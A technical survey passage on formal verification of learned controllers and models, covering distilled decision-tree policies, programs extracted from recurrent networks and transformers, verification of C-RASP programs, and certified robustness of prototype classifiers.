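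The proof that this tree is stable uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and decreases as the system moves. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and covered every state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero. It used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so this proof, too, is for a simplified cart-pole.

### Continuous time

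A digital controller reads the state at fixed moments and keeps its action constant until the next reading. A proof that covers only those moments can miss unsafe behavior between them. For example, a drone might leave its safe corridor and return before the next reading.

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that covers the time between readings. The method starts with the set of all permitted starting states and passes it down the tree. If a question such as "is x at most 3?" divides the set, the method follows both pieces. Each piece ends at a leaf with one action. The method then computes a larger set that contains every state the system could pass through before the next reading, and checks whether this set touches an unsafe state. If all the new sets lie inside sets already explored, no new states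 can appear, and the result holds forever.

A tree with four leaves can split every set into four pieces at each reading, so there can be up to 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, pieces after 30 readings. Schilling and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable without a time limit. With one, it is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Both results hold even for systems whose motion depends only on the chosen action. Although any single decision of a small tree is easy to check, the combined behavior of the tree and its environment can be very hard to verify.

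Trees have a disadvantage for verification because they can switch abruptly from one action to another. A neural controller with continuous outputs usually gives similar actions in similar states, which helps methods that follow whole sets of states. In Schilling and colleagues' experience, verification time depends mainly on how often the set of reachable states straddles a decision boundary, and the number of nodes may not predict it well.

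They obtained the following proofs for trees distilled from networks:

| System | Nodes in the tree | Proved behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) | 177 | stays in its corridor and reaches the end within 30 control periods |
| Cart-pole | 5 | keeps the pole within a small angle of upright forever |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | 7 and 9 | swings its free end up to a target height |
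| Mountain car | 9 | reaches the top within 132 steps |

Each proof holds for one tree and one set of starting states. According to König and colleagues, the mountain-car proof covers at most 30% of the standard starting positions. In a preliminary attempt, Schilling and colleagues could not verify cart-pole with the pole initially hanging down, which is a much harder control task.

The quadrotor allows a rough comparison with verifying a network directly, because another group had already verified the network used to train the tree. That group had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes to verify. Verifying the tree for all the starting states at once took less than seven minutes, though with a different tool. The proof for the tree did not rely on the earlier proof for the network.

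### Unknown environments

The methods above need equations that describe the environment, and for many real systems nobody has them. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) replace the equations with a learned model in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. They run a trained policy, record what happens, and train a network, called an encoder, that assigns each state to one of a finite number of codes. Training also produces a small model of how the environment moves between codes and a distilled policy that chooses actions based on the code. Existing software can then compute, for example, the probability that the distilled policy reaches a failure state in the small model.

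This result is about the learned model, so it needs a bound that connects the model to the real environment. Let L_R be the average error in the model's predicted reward, and let L_P be the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next code. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later events count for less. The average difference in behavior between a real state and its code is then at most

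(L_R + γ·L_P) / (1 − γ)

This difference covers a family of properties, including the discounted probability of reaching a failure. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the errors by 100. If both L_R and L_P are 0.0005, the bound is about 0.1.

The bound is much weaker for particular states. If two states share a code, the limit on the difference between them is the same expression multiplied by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. If the policy spends a thousandth of its time in each, the multiplier is 2,000, which turns a bound of 0.1 into 200. That bound is vacuous, since a probability cannot exceed 1. This seriously limits the bound's use for safety, because dangerous states are often ones that a good policy rarely visits.

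Delgrange and colleagues estimate the errors from samples, so their guarantee is statistical, with a stated confidence. They also assume that the policy's long-run behavior does not depend on where it starts, that rewards are bounded, and that the encoder never gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same code. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez changed the training to directly reduce the quantities in the bound. This made distillation up to 10 times faster, and they used the resulting models to verify properties of the time until failure.

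The guarantee covers the distilled policy running in the real environment. It does not cover the original network, even though training makes the two policies behave more alike. The deployed controller also includes the encoder, so a person can inspect how the policy maps codes to actions but still has to trust a neural network to assign the codes.

### Verifying a tree while the network stays in use

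Some researchers verify a tree but intend to keep running the network. For example, *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a ReLU network into a tree that chooses the same action on every input, using the kind of exact translation described in the previous section. A proof about the tree therefore also holds for the network, apart from rounding errors. The algorithm adds a question about a ReLU only if that ReLU is on for some inputs in the current region and off for others. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off within a region, the algorithm adds questions about which output is largest.

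On mountain car, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network, and on cart-pole it was up to twice as fast. The networks were very small, though. One mountain-car network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the cart-pole networks in the published comparison had one or two hidden layers of 8. For a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the tree's size grows only polynomially with the network's width. But the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the method becomes impractical for controllers with many inputs. The tree's questions also compare weighted sums of all the inputs, which makes it much harder to read than a tree whose questions each involve a single quantity.

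Approximate trees need an actual bound on their agreement with the network, and the available bounds can be far too loose. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied simulated drones that exchange messages and move around a 20-by-20 grid to reach three targets. For a team of five drones, they distilled the networks into trees with about 1,800 questions each. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. In a model built from the trees, the team met 16 of 18 specifications, including all five about safety. The estimated probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

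To apply this result to the networks, they considered how long the two kinds of policy stay together. If a tree and a network start from the same state and choose the same actions, their episodes are identical. Suppose they disagree at each step with probability at most ε. Over H steps, the probability of any disagreement is then at most H·ε, so

P(collision with the network) ≤ P(collision with the tree) + H·ε

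With 200 steps per episode and an ε of 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2, which is useless as a bound on a probability. To guarantee a collision probability below 1%, ε would have to be under 0.000035, or about one disagreement in 29,000 decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is vacuous and rely on simulation instead. The networks collided in 0.2% of simulated episodes, close to the 0.3% computed from the trees. This is reassuring, but the simulation measures the networks' collision rate directly, so it would be equally good evidence about the networks if nobody had verified the trees.

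The result for the trees is not a strict proof either. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal analyze the drones in pairs and estimate the behavior of the others from 1,000 recorded episodes. For seven drones, they put the worst-case error from this step at 1.68 percentage points and conclude that the collision probability stays below the 1% limit. But they estimate that probability at 0.41% before adding the error, so the worst case is about 2.1%, above the limit.

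### The case for deploying the tree

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued influentially for using the readable model itself. A separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that was right for every input would compute the same function and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user often can't tell when. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, since simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data have meaningful, well-organized features.

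The drone study supports the first part of this argument, since 97.9% agreement was much too low for a useful guarantee. Even when the translation is exact, a developer may have reason to keep the original network, because the equivalent tree can be much larger. Chang and colleagues found that their trees took longer to run as the networks gained layers, so it might make sense to verify the tree and run the network.

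Whether a readable policy costs performance depends on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and compared their average rewards:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
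| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker (a simulated two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the simpler tasks the tree did about as well as the network, and on lunar lander it did better. On the running and walking robots it got roughly half the network's reward. A larger tree may narrow that gap. Bastani and colleagues extracted a half-cheetah tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher, although that teacher was much weaker than the one in the table. Neither study verified a half-cheetah tree, and a tree that large can't be understood at a glance.

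Ringer and Tokic also pruned their trees to make them easier to read. In a version of lunar lander with continuous controls, the average reward was about 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves, and 206 with 32 leaves. Scores varied widely between episodes, so some of these differences may be noise. Pruning changes the policy unless it only merges leaves that have the same action, and once the policy changes, any certificate from before the pruning no longer applies.

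Imitation also doesn't guarantee the best or smallest tree. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) therefore searches for tree policies directly, without needing a good teacher or equations for the environment. An ensemble of many trees can represent more complex policies than one small tree. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) adapts a verification method for neural policies to such ensembles, using a solver designed for them. An ensemble may be easier to verify than a network, but a person can no longer follow a decision by reading down a single path.

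Another limit is that these trees need symbolic inputs. The Pong tree works with the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, so another system has to extract these from the screen. If that system is a neural network and misjudges the ball's position, the tree can follow its rules perfectly and still miss. Bastani and colleagues consider symbolic inputs a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of the environment in the same terms anyway. Such models exist for many robots, but not for conversations with people or traffic in a busy city, except in a very simplified form.

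Some tasks also require large trees. A tree with a fixed answer at each leaf can give at most one answer per leaf, so a tree with 1,000 leaves can give at most 1,000 different replies. Even a yes-or-no question can require an enormous tree. Suppose a controller must determine whether an even number of 30 switches is on, and each question in the tree checks one switch. Flipping any switch changes the answer, so every path must check all 30, and the tree needs 2³⁰ leaves, or more than a billion.

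A program with a loop can do the same job in a few lines. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and colleagues (2018) used a trained network to guide a search for policies written in a small programming language. Their programs drove a simulated race car more smoothly than the neural policies and transferred more easily to new tracks. But Bastani and colleagues report that networks outperformed these programmatic policies even on cart-pole.

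## Programs and automata extracted from trained networks

A short program can compute the same function as a decision tree with a billion leaves, so a program can replace a network on tasks where a tree would be far too large. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed replacing the most powerful AI systems with programs. A network would learn the task, a second AI system would extract what the network had learned as code, and a computer would check a proof that the code meets its specification.

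### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." A network learns well because its errors change smoothly as its weights change, so training can improve all the weights a little at a time. A search through all possible programs has no such guidance. After training, this smoothness no longer matters, and ordinary code can run on the same parallel hardware.

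Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would replace the network with the verified program, as VIPER does with its trees, so it needs no bound on how closely the two agree. They expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

The plan also relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system could write both the program and its proof, as long as people control the specification and the checker. Hardware would then run only code that has a valid proof. AI has become much better at finding formal proofs since 2023, which makes this part of the plan more plausible.

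Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of a very capable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof. Even if a system is safe, every proof of its safety might be too long to find or check, as the complexity results for ReLU networks suggest.

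Someone also has to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro leave this to people, with help from AI, and suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to formalize.

The biggest uncertainty is whether anyone can extract a program that is small enough to verify but keeps the network's useful abilities. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little or no loss of performance. Huang and colleagues, who built the transformer decompiler, doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, because the training data are so varied, but they think the model might still contain simple programs for individual tasks. So far, the evidence comes from much smaller networks.

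### Automata and programs from recurrent networks

Much of the early work used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and summarize what they have read in a list of numbers called the state. A finite automaton has far fewer states, so an analyst who wants to turn a network into one has to decide which of the network's states to treat as the same. One method from the 1990s cuts the range of each number into equal intervals, which divides the possible states into regions, and treats all states in a region as the same. Cutting each range in two gives 256 regions for a state of 8 numbers, but about 10³⁰ for a state of 100.

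Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the L* algorithm instead of fixing the regions in advance. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of queries. The first is whether a particular string should be accepted, which they answer by running the network. The second is a request for a string on which a proposed automaton is wrong. Answering the second kind exactly is probably intractable, so they approximate the answer.

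To do this, the method builds a second, rougher automaton by grouping the network's states into regions, starting with a single region that contains all of them. It then compares this automaton with the one from L*. If the two disagree about a string, the network's classification of that string shows which one is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the rougher automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two.

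Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network. But the process can end with two automata that agree with each other and still differ from the network, so it gives no bound on how closely the extracted automaton agrees with the network. For some networks it runs for a long time and produces more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limit time or size and return the latest automaton from L*. The method is better suited to finding faults. Some of their networks had perfect accuracy on training and test data, yet the extraction revealed strings that the networks misclassified.

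Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract Python programs instead. They look for the smallest recurrent network that reaches perfect test accuracy on a task, simplify its weights, and examine the states it passes through. In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turn out to be the output digit and the carry. Treating each cluster as a single symbol turns the network into a lookup table, and the method then searches for the shortest formula that fits the table. If c and d are the next two digits and b is the carry, the result is

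output = b XOR c XOR d

next carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the standard way to add binary numbers. (XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.)

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It often failed because noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so that no simple formula fit, even when a person could see the intended rule. It also failed when the network stored information as a continuous quantity, as in the task of finding the most frequent number in a list, because the states then formed no distinct clusters.

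An extracted program can be correct but hard to read. One program for summing the last five numbers in a list keeps the five most recent numbers and adds them. Another, extracted with fewer or different simplification steps, also gives the right answer, but it starts its variables at values such as 198, −11 and 483 and mixes them at every step.

Michaud and colleagues then proved that the binary addition program is correct for all pairs of 10-digit inputs. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added statements about what stays true each time the loop repeats. The verifier then checked these statements.

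The proof is about the program, but here it would have been easy to check the network on every input too. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, pairs of 10-digit binary numbers, which would fill 16 of the 65,536-sample batches the researchers used to test their networks. For 64-digit numbers there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, too many to test exhaustively.

### Decompiling transformers

The programs Huang and colleagues extract from transformers are written in a language called D-RASP, which has operations for attention, for the MLPs and for turning the result into next-token scores.

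The first step is a translation that would be exact if the transformer's layer normalization were linear. Layer normalization rescales each vector before an attention or MLP step:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor changes with the input, so the contributions of different parts of the vector can't be separated. The method therefore replaces it with a fixed scaling factor γ′:

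(x − mean) · γ′ + β

Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement never changes the result, some D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the transformer, and they show how to construct it from the weights. In practice, they train γ′ to keep the outputs close to the original transformer's, so the match is only approximate.

The program is very long because it has a separate variable for each path information can take through the transformer. It starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Each attention head adds a new version of every existing variable. With four heads, the first layer turns 2 variables into 10, and the MLP step doubles these to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number by 10. Most lines of the program compare pairs of variables, so the number of lines grows by up to about a hundredfold per layer. The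 four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character therefore needed 16 million lines before pruning, while a one-layer version with four heads needs only 56.

The second step shortens the program. The method attaches a gate to each connection, then trains the gates to shut off as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original's. It starts with groups of connections, which avoids writing out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining learned tables and functions with simple operations from a library, such as checking whether two tokens are equal or choosing the largest entry.

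The resulting program for copying a list with no repeated tokens has two main operations. The first records, at each position, which token came just before it. The second finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one, and outputs the token there. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23. It finds the position whose recorded token is 23, which holds 6, and writes 6. Reading the program also shows where it could fail. If 23 appears twice in the list, two positions match, and the program has no rule for choosing between them.

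Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They compared programs with transformers on random strings across the whole range. For each task, the table uses the transformer that did best on longer strings:

| Tasks | Worked on longer strings | Did not work on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8, all decompiled | 3, none decompiled |
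| 17 formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14, of which 9 decompiled | 3, none decompiled |

The three algorithmic failures were copying with repeated tokens, binary addition, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. The pattern supports an existing conjecture that transformers learn to handle longer inputs when a short program solves the task. If the conjecture is right, failure on longer inputs may be a sign that no short program solves the task.

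The link is not perfect, though. The method could not decompile five transformers that handled every tested length of their formal languages almost perfectly, because fixing the layer normalization changed their outputs too much. One of these languages was balanced brackets nested at most 3 deep, even though the method worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12.

Retraining the same transformer can also change the outcome of decompilation. For each algorithmic task on which they had decompiled a model, Huang and colleagues trained ten copies, changing only the random seed. All ten copies trained to find the most frequent character gave the same program. Of the ten trained to count from one number to another, only one could be decompiled. A developer who retrains a network therefore has to extract and check the program again.

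They also selected six transformers that were at least 99.4% accurate on strings of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest strings. To test whether the method had failed because it had to match erratic behavior on long strings, they compared outputs only on the shorter ones. Decompilation then worked for three of the six. The method still found no adequate program for the other three, even though they were almost perfectly accurate at these lengths.

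Huang and colleagues chose their 90% threshold for success "based on common sense." The program and the model agree on a string only if they make the same prediction at every position that counts in training, so one different prediction at those positions counts as disagreement on the whole string. Neither the fixed layer normalization nor the pruning has a proven bound on the error it introduces, so the final program may not be exact even though the translation in the first step is.

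### Proving properties of C-RASP programs

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) starts from programs rather than networks. The programs are written in C-RASP, a counting language that theorists use to study transformers. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each of which produces a number or a true-or-false value at every position in a string. The program accepts the string if the last rule is true at the last position.

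Their program for balanced brackets has four rules:

1. L is the number of "[" symbols so far.
2. R is the number of "]" symbols so far.
3. V is true if L < R.
4. D is true if V has never been true and L = R.

The third rule detects a closing bracket that has no partner. For the string "[ ] ] [", the rules give these values:

| Symbol | L | R | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | false | false |
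| ] | 1 | 1 | false | true |
| ] | 1 | 2 | true | false |
| [ | 2 | 2 | false | false |

At the end, there are two brackets of each kind, but the program still rejects the string because V was true at the third position.

To verify such programs, Jiang and colleagues translate them into Lustre, a language for control software in embedded systems. A Lustre variable is a stream with one value per time step, and its definition can refer to its previous value. The rule for L, for example, becomes "the previous value of L, plus 1 if the current symbol is '['." The model checker Kind2 then tries to prove that a statement is true at every step for every possible input. If the statement is false, Kind2 can return an input that makes it false.

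A proof for strings of every length needs some form of induction. For example, an analyst might want to show that the bracket program never accepts a string of odd length. Each symbol adds 1 to either L or R, so L + R always equals the number of symbols read. The program accepts only if L = R, so every accepted string has length 2L, which is even. Kind2 can't settle every question about C-RASP programs, because the general problem is undecidable.

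Kind2 can also check whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they accept exactly the same strings. Jiang and colleagues use this to simplify programs. They start from a program that serves as the specification and search, through small random changes, for a simpler one that fits a set of examples. Kind2 then checks whether the two are equivalent. If they are not, the researchers add the string on which they differ to the examples and continue the search.

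The table shows some of the results, along with the accuracy of a program found from 1,000 examples without any verification:

| Language | Accuracy without verification | Rounds of checking | Search time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-length strings of a's | 100% | 4 | 1.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Balanced brackets, any depth | 99.5% | 21 | 27.7 s | 41.7 s |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 100% | 22 | 88.7 s | 42.4 s |
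| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | 100% | 27 | 63.9 s | 90.8 s |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 3 | 98.0% | 12 | no result in 300 s | no result in 300 s |

The accuracy figures come from held-out strings. For brackets of any depth, the unverified program was right on 99.5% of those strings. With counterexamples from Kind2, the search found a program that is provably right on strings of every length.

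Jiang and colleagues also tried a task closer to a typical safety requirement. The program had to fit a set of labeled examples and provably never accept a string that the specification rejects. The search succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages. It did not find a program within the time limit for the language of balanced brackets nested to any depth.

An equivalence proof certifies the intended behavior only if the specification program is correct, and two of the specification programs in the paper do not match their descriptions. One should accept strings that contain at least one a, but as printed it counts b's. The other should accept strings with at least as many a's as b's, but its comparison is reversed. These may be only printing errors, but a proof of equivalence to either program as printed would certify the wrong behavior.

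Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare with their verified programs. Their verified program for even-length strings of a's is right on every string, but the transformer trained on this language was right on 69% of strings of the lengths used in training and 53% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

### Joining extraction and verification

Huang and colleagues test extracted programs against the trained networks they came from, while Jiang and colleagues prove properties of programs that do not come from a network. For at least five languages, including brackets nested at most two deep, the first group extracted a program from a transformer and the second verified a program, but neither group verified an extracted program.

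Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs compute exactly the same functions as D-RASP programs that round their intermediate results to a fixed precision, have only certain kinds of numbers in their tables, and do not use the position variable. One could therefore translate an extracted D-RASP program of this kind into C-RASP and then into Lustre, and use Kind2 to attempt the property check.

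However, the translation in the proof could be far too large. It creates a separate true-or-false rule for each value that each number can take, and it hard-codes functions such as MLPs. For a function of three 8-bit numbers, a complete table of results could need 2²⁴ entries (about 16.8 million). The longest program that Jiang and colleagues print has 20 rules.

Some learned functions look much simpler than their tables. In the program extracted for brackets nested at most four deep, one learned function appears to allow a closing bracket exactly when there have been more opening brackets than closing ones. C-RASP can express this in one comparison. An analyst could write this comparison by hand but would then have to prove that it matches the learned function on every input that can occur.

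The remaining step is to prove a bound on how much the short program and the transformer can disagree. The exact translation could help because it identifies where the two can differ. Apart from rounding, any difference comes from the fixed layer normalization, the connections that pruning removed, and the simpler operations that replaced learned ones. An analyst could prove that the two agree on every string up to the transformer's maximum length by bounding the combined effect of these changes on the output scores, if the bound were small enough that no prediction could change. Errors can grow as they pass through later layers, so a useful bound may be hard to get. No such proof is possible for a program that already disagrees with the transformer on some test strings, unless the analyst excludes those strings from the claim.

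Unless agreement is proved for every input, it matters a great deal whether the transformer runs the same algorithm as the program, because a shared algorithm is the main reason to expect agreement on untested strings. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that similar behavior is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Two such transformers could agree on most test lists but err on different ones.

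Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids this problem because the program runs in place of the network. Huang and colleagues' three-line program for finding the most frequent character could replace the transformer it was extracted from today. But people already knew how to write programs for that task and the others in these experiments. The plan is most valuable for abilities that nobody knows how to program, such as translation, and nobody has yet extracted a program to verify for any of those.

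## Prototype classifiers and the distances they rely on

The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from transformers only approximate those transformers. A prototype classifier computes its answer directly from the input's similarity to stored examples, called prototypes, so a description of this final step needs no bound on how closely it agrees with the model.

The simplest version, a nearest-prototype classifier, gives each input the label of the closest prototype. A developer can use the training examples as prototypes, but adjusting the prototypes during training usually gives better accuracy with fewer of them.

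### A certificate from the triangle inequality

Suppose the prototype nearest to an input is at distance 3, and the nearest prototype with a different label is at distance 7. Someone then changes the input by a distance δ. By the triangle inequality, a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The distance to the first prototype can therefore grow to at most 3 + δ, and the distance to any prototype with a different label can shrink to no less than 7 − δ. The label stays the same as long as 3 + δ is less than 7 − δ, so no change smaller than 2 can alter the answer. In general, if the two distances are d₁ and d₂, the certified radius is

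(d₂ − d₁) / 2

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved this for a broad class of distances, including ordinary straight-line distance, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*. The classifier has to compute both distances anyway, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

The true safe distance can be larger than this radius. If the prototypes lie on opposite sides of the input, they are 10 apart, and the boundary halfway between them is 2 from the input. If they lie in the same direction, they are 4 apart, and the boundary is 5 from the input. For straight-line distance and two prototypes a distance D apart, the exact safe distance is (d₂² − d₁²) / (2D), or 20/D in this example.

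In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) calculated the exact safe distance for classifiers with thousands of prototypes in about half a second per image. They tested changes of size up to 1.58 on images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of size 1.58 could turn two pixels from black to white and a third most of the way, or alter every pixel by about 0.056. An image counts as certified if the classifier gets it right and provably keeps the same answer under every change up to this size.

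| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of Saralajew and colleagues, simple formula | 95.8% | 34.4% |
| The same prototypes, exact calculation | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Prototypes of Voráček and Hein, exact calculation | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| Best neural network with a non-probabilistic certificate in their comparison | 97.0% | 62.8% |

The first two rows describe the same model, so the simple formula missed about half of the images that were safe. Prototype classifiers do not always beat networks, though. When the limit was 0.3 for each pixel separately, the best networks in the comparison had a certified accuracy of about 93%, compared with 81% for the best prototype classifier.

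The certificate does not require the correct label, so a system can compute it for every new input and refuse to answer when the radius is too small. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on MNIST, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel. If the system accepts an image, an attacker cannot have changed the classifier's label by altering an original digit within that limit. The system also rejected about 20% of the unaltered test digits. An accepted answer can still be wrong, because the classifier may have misclassified the original.

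The rule applies to every input, but each of these certificates covers only the neighborhood of one input. Certifying 73% of a test set does not certify the next image, which needs its own calculation.

Some prototype classifiers can be checked over their whole input domain. With straight-line distance, the region closest to each prototype has flat sides, so linear inequalities describe it exactly. Suppose a specification forbids the label "healthy" for any patient whose blood pressure is above some level. An analyst could use linear programming to check whether the region around any "healthy" prototype contains such a patient. If none does, the specification holds for every possible patient record. This works when the specification concerns an input such as blood pressure, but nobody knows how to write "contains a pedestrian" as a short list of inequalities on pixels.

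### Measuring distance on a network's features

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing. Moving a bird slightly to the left can change a large share of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten possible labels, a classifier that used 1,280 prototypes and straight-line pixel distance was only 48.6% accurate. Developers therefore usually pass images through a neural network first and measure the distance between the resulting features, which are lists of numbers that describe an image or parts of it.

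Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced an influential model of this kind, ProtoPNet. (Rudin, who argued for deploying readable models, is a coauthor.) Their main example identifies 200 species of birds. A network turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch with between 128 and 512 numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has 10 prototypes. For every prototype, the model finds the closest patch in the photograph, at distance d, and computes the similarity

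log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. The similarity is high when d is close to zero and falls toward zero as d grows. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species a score, and the highest score wins. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for a stored woodpecker head and 4.4 for a stored wing.

During training, the developers replace each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that each prototype has a real picture people can look at. This changes the model slightly, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes do not move far and the winning species has a large enough lead. With 10 prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9, which is more than the woodpecker's head and wing similarities combined. In practice,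 ProtoPNet was between 76% and 80% accurate across six types of network, at most 3.5 percentage points below the same networks without prototypes.

### Dividing by the Lipschitz constant

If a nearest-prototype classifier uses features, distances of 3 and 7 still give a radius of 2, but this is now a distance between features. To convert it into a permitted change to the image, the analyst needs to know how much the network can stretch distances. The network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the smallest number for which

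distance between the features of x and y ≤ L × distance between x and y

holds for every pair of images x and y. Changing the image by δ moves its features by at most L × δ, so the certified radius in the image is 2/L. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, give a general version of this result that needs the limit on stretching only around the input in question.

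If L is 1,000, the radius is 0.002. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. The certificate would therefore cover only the original image.

A bound this large is easy to reach because stretching can multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers at most doubles distances, the upper bound is 1,024. The true constant may be much smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Any proved upper bound on L gives a valid certificate, although a loose one can make the radius too small to be useful. ProtoPNet adds up many similarities, so its certificate would need a more complicated formula, which would still depend on how far the network can move the features.

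Training can reduce L, but a smaller L does not by itself improve the certificate. Dividing every feature by 10 reduces L from 1,000 to 100, but it also reduces the distances to the prototypes from 3 and 7 to 0.3 and 0.7. The feature radius falls to 0.2, and the image radius stays at 0.002. To improve the certificate, training has to reduce L by a larger factor than it reduces the gap between the two distances.

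Khan and colleagues added random noise to each training image and penalized the network when the features moved more than 0.032 times as far as the image. On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.2, while the accuracy of models trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the average change one standard attack needed to fool the classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

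The training did not enforce the limit either. At the end of training, 25% of sampled image pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded it. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 40%, but accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. Even if every sampled pair had met the limit, that would not have proved a bound, so Khan and colleagues describe their models' robustness as empirical, not certified.

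Voráček and Hein avoided the division by stating the guarantee in terms of LPIPS, a distance based on a fixed network's features that matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel distance does. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and they certified 40.5% of the images against every change up to a chosen LPIPS distance. But accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The certificate is still valid, so for the certified images these changes must have exceeded the certified LPIPS distance, even though a person would barely notice them.

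### Similarity to a person and to the model

A person who reads "this head looks like that head" assumes that the model compares heads. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNets trained to identify birds. They chose a prototype that the model had matched sensibly, such as a head, and searched for small pixel changes that would move the match elsewhere. In one example, the model then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with higher similarity than before. The predicted species remained correct, so a test of predictions alone would have missed the problem.

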